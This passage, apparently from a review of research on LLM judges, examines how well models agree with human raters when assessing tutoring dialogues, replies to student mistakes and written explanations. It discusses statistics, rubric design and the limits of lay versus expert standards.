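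The ratings of form are even less informative. GPT-4o's scores were mostly between 80% and 90% of the maximum at every level. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues take this as a sign that good form matters for every audience, as the teachers thought. But a judge that gives high marks to everything would produce the same scores, and the paper's appendix suggests that the prompts' wording may be responsible.

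*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade et al., 2026) compared ratings of individual recorded dialogues. In each dialogue, a medical student practised a consultation while fellow students played the patient and the examiner. GPT-4o-mini filled in the examiner's checklist, with items such as whether the student asked about allergies, and rated how natural, fluent and coherent each dialogue was.

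On 67 recordings, the judge's checklist scores agreed with the human examiners' at an intraclass correlation of 0.41. (This statistic resembles an ordinary correlation but can also fall when one rater scores more generously overall than another.) When the researchers counted only consultations with a patient and no documents to interpret, the correlation rose to 0.85. A likely reason is that the judge's transcript does not include material such as the X-ray a student is interpreting.

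Six people without medical training rated their impressions of 12 dialogues, two people per dialogue. They hardly agreed, with intraclass correlations of 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence. The judge's correlations with their average were 0.08, 0.46 and 0.76 respectively. The 0.76 is weak evidence that the judge can rate coherence. If two people's ratings of coherence have nothing in common, their average gives almost nothing meaningful to compare the judge with, and a few extreme dialogues out of 12 can produce a high correlation by chance. The rank correlation for coherence, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was 0.45.

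GPT-4o-mini rated recordings of people talking as less natural than dialogues written by language models, even though Bonzi and colleagues defined naturalness as resemblance to a real spoken conversation. The recordings averaged 3.21 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for dialogues written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.60 for dialogues GPT-4o-mini had written itself.

### Replies to a student's mistake

Early results for tutoring were poor even on fairly concrete questions. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, published MRBench, a collection of 1,596 replies to student mistakes in 192 mathematics conversations, written by seven language models and by expert and novice human tutors. Four annotators labelled the replies on eight dimensions and reached a kappa of 0.71 on the conversations that two of them labelled. The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer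 science but were not required to have teaching experience, so they were not fully expert.

Maurya and colleagues then tried two judges: Prometheus2, which its developers had trained to evaluate text, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model. They calculated how well each judge's scores correlated with the human labels, separately for each tutor. These are the averages over the nine tutors:

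| Dimension | Prometheus2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Locates the mistake | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Reveals the answer | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| Provides guidance | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Makes the next step clear | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Is coherent | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Has an encouraging tone | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| Sounds human | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Some of the judges' correlations were strongly negative. Llama-3.1-8B reached −0.80 for guidance in the novice tutors' replies and −0.77 for whether replies by the model Phi-3 revealed the answer. The paper attributes the judges' results to a limited understanding of teaching, but a judge that understood nothing would have correlations near zero. To get strongly negative ones, a judge has to tell the replies apart and then score them the wrong way round.

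The prompt may have caused the negative correlations. Its scale used 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", although people and models usually use higher numbers to mean more of something. If the judge followed that convention, its scores would correlate negatively with the human labels even if its judgments agreed well with them. A mistake in coding the human labels would have the same effect. Neither explanation fits the ratings for sounding human, which used the same scale but had slightly positive correlations.

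MRBench tested two small models with one prompt, and Maurya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, so it is weak evidence about judges in late 2026. Researchers still cite it as evidence that LLM judges are unreliable for tutoring. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) does so, but it also uses GPT-5 and a small trained model to rate tutors on four of the same dimensions.

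Kochmar and colleagues ran a competition on the same four dimensions in 2025. Over 50 teams developed systems using 2,476 labelled replies, then predicted the labels of 1,547 new ones. Some prompted large commercial models, while others fine-tuned small ones or combined the votes of several models. The table shows the best macro F1 for each question, alongside the score of a program that always gives the most common label.

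| Question | Most common label | Best system | Best system, two labels | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 28% | 72% | 92% | 0.71 |
| Locates the mistake | 25% | 60% | 84% | 0.57 |
| Provides guidance | 23% | 58% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Makes the next step clear | 22% | 71% | 87% | 0.61 |

The last column roughly converts the highest accuracy on each question to kappa, so that the results are easier to compare with other studies. The conversion assumes that the system with the highest accuracy used each label as often as the annotators did. For identifying the mistake, the annotators answered "yes" for 74% of replies, "to some extent" for 9% and "no" for 17%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.74² + 0.09² + 0.17², or about 0.58. The highest accuracy was 88%, which gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.71.

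Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was about 0.65 over all the questions. The best systems therefore did about as well as an annotator at recognising that a tutor had identified a mistake, and worse at recognising guidance. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because they were picked from between 86 and 153 submissions per question by their results on the test itself.

Most of the difficulty lay in the middle label, "to some extent". When the organisers merged it with "yes" (the two-label column), the best scores rose by 16 to 24 points, though part of that rise is automatic because two labels are easier to guess than three. Annotators for MRBench, which used the same scheme, had instructions to choose the middle label when they were uncertain. The label therefore partly records the annotator's doubts, which a judge cannot tell from the reply.

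The annotators may also have judged the two sets by different standards. They found at least some guidance in 77% of the development replies but only 67% of the test replies, a difference Kochmar and colleagues attribute to the inherent difficulty of judging guidance. If the annotators became stricter, a system that had perfectly learned the standard used for the development set would still score lower on the test set.

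The judges' accuracy depended heavily on who had written the replies. Across all submissions, predictions differed from the human labels for 18% of replies written by Phi-3, 20% by GPT-4, 37% by experienced teachers and 42% by Llama-3.1-8B. The same judge could therefore look good when tested on GPT-4's replies but mediocre when tested on those of experienced teachers.

Most systems failed on a dialogue about a picnic. Seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies so that each person gets the same number of each dessert. The student has to find how much each person will get, and works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but rejects this answer because the three numbers differ. GPT-4 replied that the student was correct, and the annotators decided that it had failed to identify a mistake. The human tutor replied that the answer should be 18, the total of the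 three numbers. Before labelling these replies, a judge has to work out what an ambiguous problem is asking and what the student got wrong.

### Why agreement was higher in 2026

Several studies from 2026 report much better agreement. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) used a judge to detect when a tutor gave the answer away to a student trying to extract it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to label 1,260 sessions with an AI chemistry tutor. *PIVOT* (2026) sorts tutors' turns into eight kinds, such as hints, feedback and plain assertions. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) assessed whether a student's answer after tutoring showed understanding, with language models playing both tutor and student.

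| Study | What the judge labelled | Agreement between humans | Kappa of judge with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether a turn reveals the answer | Not given | 0.81 for tutors, 0.88 for students |
| Ahtisham and colleagues | What the student and tutor do in each turn | 83% of labels | 0.86 on average |
| *PIVOT* | Which of eight moves a tutor makes | Kappa 0.85 to 1.00 per move | 0.95 |
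| Lee and colleagues | Whether the student's answer shows understanding | Kappa 0.51 and 0.55 | 0.74 to 0.91 |

**Narrower questions** account for some of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues had a model judge whether a reply reveals the answer, which was also one of the MRBench questions. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same 2024 generation as the small judge that did so badly on MRBench, but they also made the task much easier. A simple program first picked out the turns that contained the digits of the correct answer, and the judge only had to decide whether those turns gave it away. If the answer is 6, for example, a tutor who asks for 6 × 2 has used the digit without revealing the answer.

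This arrangement is weak because anything the program misses never reaches the judge. For example, a tutor could reveal the answer to the fractions problem without triggering the check by writing "five sixths" in words. The measured agreement would stay high, because it covers only the judge, not the whole procedure.

The results in *PIVOT* support the same conclusion. Its human annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other about each kind of move, so the categories must have been clear, and the judge agreed with the annotators almost perfectly too. But a judge can still read carelessly when the categories are clear. In one dialogue in *EduFair-Bench* (2026), the judge credited a tutor for asking a question that the tutor answered in the same turn.

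**Tuning prompts on the test items** also raises agreement. Zhao and colleagues refined their prompts until the judge agreed well with two human annotators, and report the final agreement on 30 examples for each kind of turn. If the two labels were equally common, one more disagreement among 30 examples would lower kappa by about 0.07.

Ahtisham and colleagues were more thorough, but their 0.86 has a similar problem. Two annotators who knew chemistry first labelled 166 utterances, discussed their differences and improved the definitions. The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 230 other utterances, and adjusted its prompt until its labels agreed well with human ones. Next, two people confirmed or replaced each of the model's labels. These corrected labels were the standard for a final check, in which the mean kappa was 0.84 for what students did and 0.79 for the tutor's moves.

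Reviewing a model's labels is easier than labelling from scratch, but it favours the model. Where two labels are defensible, a reviewer who sees the model's choice may accept it, even if they would have picked the other one. The researchers also dropped codes that were rare or unreliable. This was sensible for their purposes, but the reported agreement covers only the codes they kept.

The study of handwritten mathematics, which tested frozen prompts on new messages, found lower agreement on tutoring moves (an alpha of 0.66 to 0.69) than the chemistry tutor study (a kappa of 0.79). The two studies used different codes and statistics, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. The lower figures are still probably a better guide to the agreement to expect when a judge is used on new dialogues.

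Even accurate labels can support a wrong conclusion about teaching. In the chemistry sessions, students who were stuck rarely gave a fully correct answer right after the tutor had checked their understanding, which makes checking look harmful. Ahtisham and colleagues attribute this result partly to how they measured it, because a question like "Does that make sense?" invites a "yes", which the coding scheme could not count as a correct answer.

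Easier samples matter most in the study by Lee and colleagues. They gave each simulated student a misconception, let a tutor work on it for up to five turns, and then set the student a new problem. The judge saw the student's answer and decided whether it showed correct understanding, ignoring arithmetic slips. Three annotators with some training in mathematics made the same judgement for 200 dialogues, and their majority vote served as the standard.

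Four judges reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.91 on the 100 dialogues that the researchers classed as clean, and 0.74 to 0.87 on 100 borderline ones. The annotators agreed with each other at only 0.51 and 0.55, but if their errors were independent, a perfect judge would still reach about 0.9 against their majority vote. The judges' and annotators' kappas may also measure different things, because annotators could answer "partial" and rated three other aspects of each dialogue, while the comparison with the judges used only a yes or no about understanding.

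The kappas apply to dialogues that a language model had already found reasonably clear, which were not typical of the 2,250 in the experiment. For the clean set, automatic filters removed nearly half of the dialogues. GPT-5.4, itself one of the four judges, then rated the rest for qualities such as coherence and the relevance of the student's final answer, and the researchers chose 100 with good ratings. Even for the borderline set, they left out dialogues in which the tutor had revealed the answer or the speakers had badly confused their roles, and GPT-5.4 checked that the remaining ones were fit for evaluation.

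High overall agreement also hides the errors that matter most. GPT-5-mini matched the panel on 97 of the 100 clean dialogues. But the panel thought that only 12 of the students had failed to understand, and GPT-5-mini passed 2 of them. One of these students had a habit of splitting integrals in a way that made them harder, which the tutor was supposed to correct. The student did this again in the final problem, and GPT-5-mini gave credit for applying the formula correctly to the bad split.

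The judges were still far better than the usual alternative, a program that looks for the exact answer. Over all 2,250 dialogues, the program passed 42% of the students, while GPT-5-mini passed 81%. In about a quarter of the cases where only the judge passed the student, the student gave the right number but the program missed it because of how it was formatted. In the rest, the judge gave credit for a paraphrase or for sound reasoning. On the clean sample, the human panel passed 88% of the students, the judge 89% and the program 52%.

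It is less certain whether the pass rate measures good tutoring. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues deliberately misinformed the tutors about which misconception each student had. GPT-5-mini passed 80.8% of these students, compared with 76.6% when the tutors knew the right misconception, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perhaps the tutors ignored what they were told, or the simulated students recovered whatever the tutor did. Lee and colleagues also consider that the judge may have been unable to detect the difference in tutoring.

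**Newer models** are the remaining explanation. They help with tasks that a small model from 2024 could not follow, but it is hard to say how much they help, because none of these studies gave an old and a new judge the same items and prompt. Among recent models, the more capable ones are not reliably better judges. On the borderline dialogues in *MisconceptDialogue*, the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 0.87 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.78.

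*Agreement Is Not Validity* (October 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested recent models on a harder task, diagnosing how students were going wrong in school mathematics tutoring. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.60, Claude Opus 5 at 0.56 and GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.52, all below the target of 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance. A more capable model reached only 0.59, and changing the developer or the amount of reasoning did not raise agreement to the target either.

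The models probably did somewhat worse than a third human annotator of the same quality as the first two would have. The two annotators agreed at 0.59 before they settled their differences. By the reasoning that Uto applies to essays, a third would reach about 0.66 against the average of the other two, so 0.66 is a fairer comparison for the models than 0.59. However, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.46 to 0.71, includes 0.66.

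As in the study of legal reasoning, the models agreed with each other much more than with the humans. A researcher who checked one model's diagnoses against another's would have found reassuring agreement, including on many cases where both differed from the human consensus.

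## Judging whether help suits the learner

A judge can correctly label a tutor's question as a question without knowing whether it was the right one to ask. B's question about 2/5 and 1/2 suited Mia, who could compare the two fractions, but not Omar, who couldn't. To rate fit, a judge needs information about the student that the text may not contain. Earlier results suggest that judging fit is hard for both people and models. Raters in ELI-WHY recognised an explanation's intended audience only about half the time, and systems in the BEA competition scored lowest on guidance, the label closest to fit.

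### Evidence outside the transcript

A tutor has to give enough help to keep a student from getting stuck, but not so much that it takes away the work that would have taught them something. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, 2026) describes a real mathematics tutoring session in which a student started a new problem and said they could do it without help, but the tutor led them through every step with guiding questions. Guiding questions score well on most rubrics, but a teacher who read the transcript considered them a mistake here because they kept the student from trying the problem alone and the tutor from finding out what the student understood.

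That student had at least said what they needed. In another session, the tutor kept asking about 432 − 175 and the transcript showed no answers. The teacher who annotated it could not tell whether the student had stayed silent or nodded. The sessions also averaged 384 turns, so the remark that explains what a student needs may be hundreds of turns back.

Some remarks by students are much more informative than others. *I understand, but* (Zaninello, Bodlović and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels for the recipient's side of an explanatory dialogue. The labels distinguish saying that one understands from showing it by drawing a conclusion, and a bare "why?" from a question that reveals what is puzzling. A tutor learns little from "Why is it 5/6?" but can see the student's mistake in "Why is it 5/6 and not 2/5, when I added the tops and the bottoms?" Zaninello and colleagues had three language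 models predict the quality of dialogues, and the labels helped the models at least as much as older schemes that mainly describe the explainer.

Even a complete transcript may not reveal what the student wants from the session. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,490 chats from benchmarks and deployed tutors. Real students followed the tutor's guidance much less than the benchmarks assume, and often bypassed it to pursue their own goals. Neagu and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily harm learning. A student who understands the method and wants to check one result may need only the result, but a judge that scores every session as if the student wanted guidance would mark the tutor down for giving only that.

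### Support or challenge

Zhang and colleagues built TutorMoments, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), to test whether tutors adjust their help to the moment. They recruited 27 American teachers, all with more than three years of experience teaching mathematics. The teachers read transcripts of one-to-one tutoring for students in grades 2 to 7 and marked moments where the tutor should have made the problem more accessible (support) or asked for harder thinking, such as explaining a correct answer (challenge). On average, 3.5 teachers described each moment, and the majority view determined whether it called for support or challenge. The benchmark uses 520 moments, split evenly between the two.

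Language models then took over as tutors, each writing three turns from the transcript up to the decision point while Claude Opus 4.6 played the student. The models worked from either a plain prompt to use what they knew about great tutoring or a detailed prompt that explained the trade-off between support, too much support, and challenge. The table shows how often each tutor did what the situation required without helping too much.

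| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Support, detailed prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Challenge, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 85.8% | 20.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 83.1% | 8.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 89.6% | 22.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3% | 88.5% | 15.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 77.3% | 4.6% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5% | 71.2% | 8.8% | 49.2% |
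| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1% | 73.8% | 2.3% | 40.4% |
| Human tutors (no prompt) | 45.8% | | 18.2% | |

With the plain prompt, the models rarely challenged students and often helped too much. GPT-5.5 avoided excessive help in 17% of moments, compared with 50% for the human tutors and 60% for the best model.

The table doesn't show that models tutor better than people. As Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) explains, the teachers deliberately looked for moments where the human tutor could have done better. The models also taught simulated students, who tended to learn unrealistically well.

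The judge in TutorMoments had an easier task than the teachers. Claude Opus 4.8 read only the new turns of the conversation, not the human transcript before them, and described what the tutor had done. Further steps broke its description into short statements and turned these into labels. The judge's input included the teachers' view of what the moment called for, so it did not have to decide whether a student needed support or challenge. The study therefore tests how well models adapt as tutors, but not whether a judge could replace the teachers in making that decision.

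Zhang and colleagues checked the judge against teachers' descriptions of human tutoring, none of which they had used to develop the prompts. Its F1 was 0.93 for recognising support and 0.64 for recognising challenge. If tutors gave support in 80% of moments, a judge that always answered "yes" would already score 0.89 for support.

The judge detected only 55% of the challenges that teachers had described. The missed challenges probably lower every tutor's score, but perhaps not equally. Models with the detailed prompt mostly challenged students by asking them to justify an answer, while human tutors were much more likely to step back and let the student work. A judge could easily miss that kind of challenge because the tutor says little, which would make the human tutors' 18.2% too low relative to the models' scores.

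The only question of fit left to the judge was whether the tutor helped too much, which depends on how much help the student needed. At least one teacher had described too much help in 72% of the moments that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged, and two or more had in 36%. The model found 68% of the moments that at least one teacher had flagged and 82% of those that two or more had. The paper's figures imply that in 59% of the moments where any teacher reported too much help, only one did. Some of the others may have agreed without mentioning it, since the teachers wrote free descriptions rather than answering a fixed question.

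Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only about half as many moments as Claude Opus 4.8 when given the same prompts, which the researchers had developed on Claude. The same tutoring would therefore look much more restrained with Gemini as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the tutors, so it rated its own work.

A tutor can score highly without adapting to the student, because the scoring lets it offer both support and challenge in the same three turns. For example, a tutor that always gave a small hint and then asked "How do you know?" could get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical.

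The detailed prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8's challenge score from 20.8% to 83.1%, but its divergence stayed at about 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.33. Opus probably improved mainly by challenging students more in general, while Sonnet began to treat the two kinds of moment differently. This comparison is rough because, according to Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, small samples and the method of calculation pulled all of these values towards zero.

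### Adapting to a personality

In *PATS* (Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the judges had to decide for themselves whether the help suited the student. *PATS* describes a tutor that chooses its strategy according to the student's personality, such as role-play for a talkative student or reassurance about mistakes for an anxious one. It taught simulated third-graders, who described a picture or discussed a story. Rooein and colleagues compared it with a tutor given no information about the student's personality and another given a description of it but no list of strategies.

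Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) saw each pair of dialogues in both orders. All three significantly preferred the adapted tutor to both alternatives, but their agreement on individual pairs was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 to 0.41. If each judge preferred the adapted tutor in 75% of pairs, for instance, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that any two of them disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs.

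Educators recruited through Prolific also preferred the adapted tutor, but only by 54.7% to 45.3% over the first alternative and 54.3% to 45.7% over the second. Agreement between educators was low, with kappas of 0.14 and 0.16. Because preferences were so evenly split, these kappas mean that two educators agreed on roughly 58% of pairs, compared with about 50% by chance. Only 42% of those recruited passed the attention checks. Rooein and colleagues excluded those who failed from these figures but still doubt the results.

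The wording of the task, as well as inattention, may have contributed to the low agreement. The educators were told to pick the tutor who adapted better to the student's personality, but the question on the screen was which dialogue offered the better learning experience overall. A careful rater could answer the two differently. The LLM judges were asked only about personality, so their preferences are hard to compare with the educators'. The educators' instructions also gave examples of good adaptation, including role-play for extroverts and encouragement for introverts. The adapted tutor used these strategies, so the examples may have steered raters towards it.

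Rooein and colleagues then recruited four expert teachers for a smaller, more detailed comparison. Three of the four rated each of 40 pairs on five questions, such as which tutor motivated the student better and which suited the student's personality. The majority preferred the adapted tutor on all five. The experts and the LLM judges differed most on which tutor responded more proactively. On that question, the experts chose the adapted tutor over the one that had no information about personality in 75% of pairs, while the models did so in 45% to 65%. Each comparison had only 20 pairs, so the gap is two to six pairs.

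It is unclear whether the experts or the models were judging how well the tutoring fit the student's personality. Encouragement made up 38% of the strategies the adapted tutor used, and raters may like an encouraging tutor for any student. A useful control would be a tutor using the strategies meant for the opposite personality. Judges rating fit should prefer the matching tutor, but those who simply liked warmth and role-play would often have no reason to.

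### Questions that leave nothing to do

An error in *EduFair-Bench* shows how a model judge can mistake the appearance of good teaching for good teaching. The study compared labels from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with those of three researchers in AI for education on 180 tutor turns. In one chemistry dialogue, a student guessed the word "supercritical". The tutor confirmed it and asked whether the student could recall the reason for the name, then immediately added that it referred to passing a critical point on the phase diagram. The judge credited the tutor with guiding the student and leaving them something to do. The annotators rejected both labels, and the rubric explicitly excludes questions that the tutor answers in the same turn.

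*EduFair-Bench* attributes the error to the judge's reliance on the question mark and the words "Can you recall". The prompt may also have contributed, because it notes that a question can count as guidance even if it leaks the answer. The judge did mark this turn as leaking, so it may have followed the note and neglected the exclusion. The rubric in *REAT* (2026), a tutoring framework with a built-in critic, is clearer on this point. It calls the habit "pseudo-scaffolding" and gives it at most 2 points out of 4.

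Suppose tutor B does not wait for a reply and writes: "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? It's less, so your answer can't be right. Use sixths and you get 5/6." A judge that relies on the question mark would rate this as highly as the original. If the rubric scores whether the tutor left the student a question to answer, that rating is wrong for every student. Whether the reply suits the student, however, depends on what the student can do. Mia loses a step she could have taken herself, but Omar could not have taken it, so the longer reply may suit him better than the original. A judge that gave both versions the same high rating for engaging the student would be wrong about Mia and right about Omar only by luck.

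According to *EduFair-Bench*, the error doesn't undermine the main results, because the study compared how each tutor treated different groups of students, and the judge would inflate scores equally for all groups. This defence doesn't apply to comparisons between tutors, because the judge would inflate the scores of a tutor that habitually answers its own questions more than those of one that waits for the student.

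A rubric's wording can also confuse the form of help with its fit to the learner. In *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis (2025) name one criterion "appropriate support without giving answers directly", but ask raters only whether the tutor helped without directly giving the answer. The judge's median kappa with twelve human raters was 0.62, across only six dialogues written by GPT-4o. Even perfect agreement on that question would not show that the judge could tell whether withholding the answer was appropriate.

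### Two readings of disagreement

When experts disagree about whether help suits a learner, there may be no single right answer. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), a study of comments on more than 20,000 drafts by learners of English, supports this. Teachers' agreement on some of the ratings was low. In some cases the raters reviewed their ratings, and each stood by their own and gave a reason. If the differences had come from carelessness, at least one rater should have backed down. The teachers' ratings were also only weakly related to which comments students liked, so asking the students would not have settled the disagreement.

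On this reading, a judge can differ from the majority without being wrong. In TutorMoments, the teachers who commented were unanimous 68% of the time on whether a moment called for support and 63% of the time on whether it called for challenge. Suppose three teachers had judged every moment and were unanimous on 65%. Two teachers picked at random would then agree on about 77% of moments, and a judge that matched individual teachers that often would be about as good as another teacher. Its verdict on a particular student would be clearly wrong only if no competent teacher would defend it, as with praise for replying "try again" to Omar. A majority label would still help predict what most teachers would prefer.

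The other possibility is that a poor rubric leads experts to answer different questions. A mismatch between a judge and the majority is then weak evidence about the judge, and researchers should fix the rubric and collect new ratings before calling the judge wrong. The conflicting questions in *PATS* are the clearest case. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar problem in TutorMoments, because teachers may have been thinking of different points in the same passage. A student who needs support at the start of a passage may be ready for a challenge ten turns later.

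Better rubrics can raise agreement considerably. The annotators for *EduFair-Bench* refined their rubrics in four workshops. Their independent labels then agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 to 1.00, and the judge agreed with them at 0.79 to 1.00. Scale Labs had expert tutors write the rubrics for TutorBench, a benchmark covering six science and mathematics subjects. On 250 examples, agreement averaged 0.75 between people and 0.78 between people and the judge.

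But a rubric can also raise agreement by leaving out whether the help suits the student. The final version in *EduFair-Bench* counts a tutor's turn as guidance if it contains a specific, useful question and doesn't answer it. People can agree on this because they don't have to decide whether the student needed the question. C's "try again" would fail the criterion even for Lena, who had only slipped and needed nothing more. Agreement with experts on such a rubric shows that a judge can recognise a teaching move, but not that it can tell whether the student needs one.

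The two readings call for different remedies, and asking raters who disagree to explain their ratings can help tell them apart. If the raters understood the criterion differently, the rubric needs work. If they understood it the same way and still stand by their ratings, they probably disagree about teaching. The published evidence suggests that both happen, but the TutorMoments figures don't distinguish between them.

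Their explanations may also show that they imagined different students. One teacher prefers B because they assume the student who wrote 2/5 can compare fractions, while another prefers A because they assume the student can't. One of these assumptions is right, but the transcript doesn't show which, so a judge that sides with the majority is still guessing. Asking the student whether 2/5 or 1/2 is larger would settle it.

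## Written explanations and the need for subject knowledge

A medicine leaflet explains the medicine without a conversation, so its text doesn't show what the reader already knows. Raters therefore mostly judge whether the content is correct and sufficient, which can require much more knowledge than labelling a teaching move. For example, a rater needs to know the medicine to notice that a leaflet's list of side effects omits the most dangerous one, though anyone can see that side effects are mentioned.

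### Explanations that anyone can check

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as judges of explanations that require no special knowledge. It collected 3,500 short explanations of answers to commonsense questions, and five crowd workers rated each one on eight criteria. They said which answer the explanation supported, how much new information it added and how good it was overall. They also said whether it was well written, relevant and factual, whether it contrasted the possible answers, and whether it included anything unnecessary.

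*Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (Brassard, 2025), a dissertation that extends this work, gives examples of rated explanations. One question asks whether a man has mosquito bites because he fell asleep on his couch or because he went camping in the woods. A top-rated explanation is that mosquitoes are rare indoors and common in wooded areas. Another question asks why someone refilled a water bottle. The explanation that water kept in the fridge would not need refilling got two stars out of five.

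The larger models agreed with the crowd workers about as well as another crowd worker would. Agreement among the five human raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.57 across the criteria. Replacing a randomly chosen rater with GPT-4o raised it to 0.59, while using the weakest judges lowered it to 0.54. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority vote, ranging from 0.90 for whether an explanation contrasts the answers to 0.46 for whether it contains unnecessary information. For factual accuracy, the correlation was 0.69.

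Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing human raters completely, because a judge that resembles one crowd worker is no substitute for the majority vote of five. When they added a model to two human raters, the resulting votes correlated with the original majority at 0.83, compared with 0.89 when they added a third human. This comparison favours the human, because that person's vote was already part of the original majority.

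Even on everyday facts, the crowd workers' alpha for accuracy was only 0.40, probably in part because one label dominated. The majority called 84% of the explanations factual.

Brassard also found that judges were too sensitive to changes in the prompt, such as the order and wording of the instructions. Most models did best with a word-for-word copy of the human raters' guidelines. The researchers chose this prompt because its ratings correlated best with human ratings, so the published correlations are probably somewhat too high.

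In another test, Brassard edited explanations to change one quality at a time, for instance by negating a true statement or deleting everything after the first sentence. The 540 test pairs included only edits that changed the human ratings in the intended way. The judges reacted more strongly than people did to some edits and less strongly to others.

### What lay raters miss

Crowd workers know enough about mosquitoes to serve as a standard, but *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) found that they may not know enough about machine learning. The study used dialogues in which people asked why a program had made a prediction about their loan application or diabetes risk. The original system answered with fixed templates. The researchers had a language model write alternative answers from the same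 information, and nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated both versions from 1 to 5.

Both groups found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. They differed on accuracy:

| What the answer used | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay raters: template | Lay raters: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge, given as text | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
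| Changes that would reverse the prediction | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| How much each input mattered | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| All answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts marked the model down most on its explanations of how much each input mattered. These explanations described a bar chart whose direction the researchers had changed to make it easier for lay people to read. The researchers explained the change in the prompt, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention and got the direction wrong.

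According to the paper's summary, lay raters found the model's answers more accurate, but the overall difference of 0.2 points in their ratings was not statistically significant. A safer reading is that they missed a drop in accuracy that the experts saw. The experts are also a weak standard, since even among the three most consistent raters in each group, alpha for accuracy was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people. A technical fault also hid some of the charts from participants. The experts' averages are therefore much more informative than any single rating.

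A judge that reproduced the lay ratings perfectly would rate the model's answers above the templates on every criterion, including accuracy. Anyone who had validated it only against lay ratings would have no reason to doubt that result.

Imperfect agreement with lay raters is also hard to interpret. Suppose lay raters and experts prefer the same explanation in 70 of 100 pairs, and a judge matches the lay raters in 80. If the judge's 20 mismatches all fall among the 30 pairs on which experts and lay raters disagree, it matches the experts in 90 pairs. If they all fall among the other 70, it matches the experts in only 50, which is no better than chance. The judge's agreement with lay raters is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires at least a sample of expert ratings.

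A clearer rubric doesn't solve the problem if it covers only what lay people can see. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for explanations that was designed to be simple enough for anyone to use. Its eight qualities include grammar, coherence, conciseness and the plausibility of the evidence, but correctness isn't listed separately. Tutor D's story about the marbles, which defends 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, is coherent and concise, and a student who makes that mistake would probably find it plausible.

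### Judges compared with specialists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. In each field, the specialists and GPT-4 read 25 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer. For each question, they also compared the answers on two narrower points.

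| Criterion | Agreement with dietitians | Agreement with psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 70% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% |
| Educational value | 55% | 60% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% |

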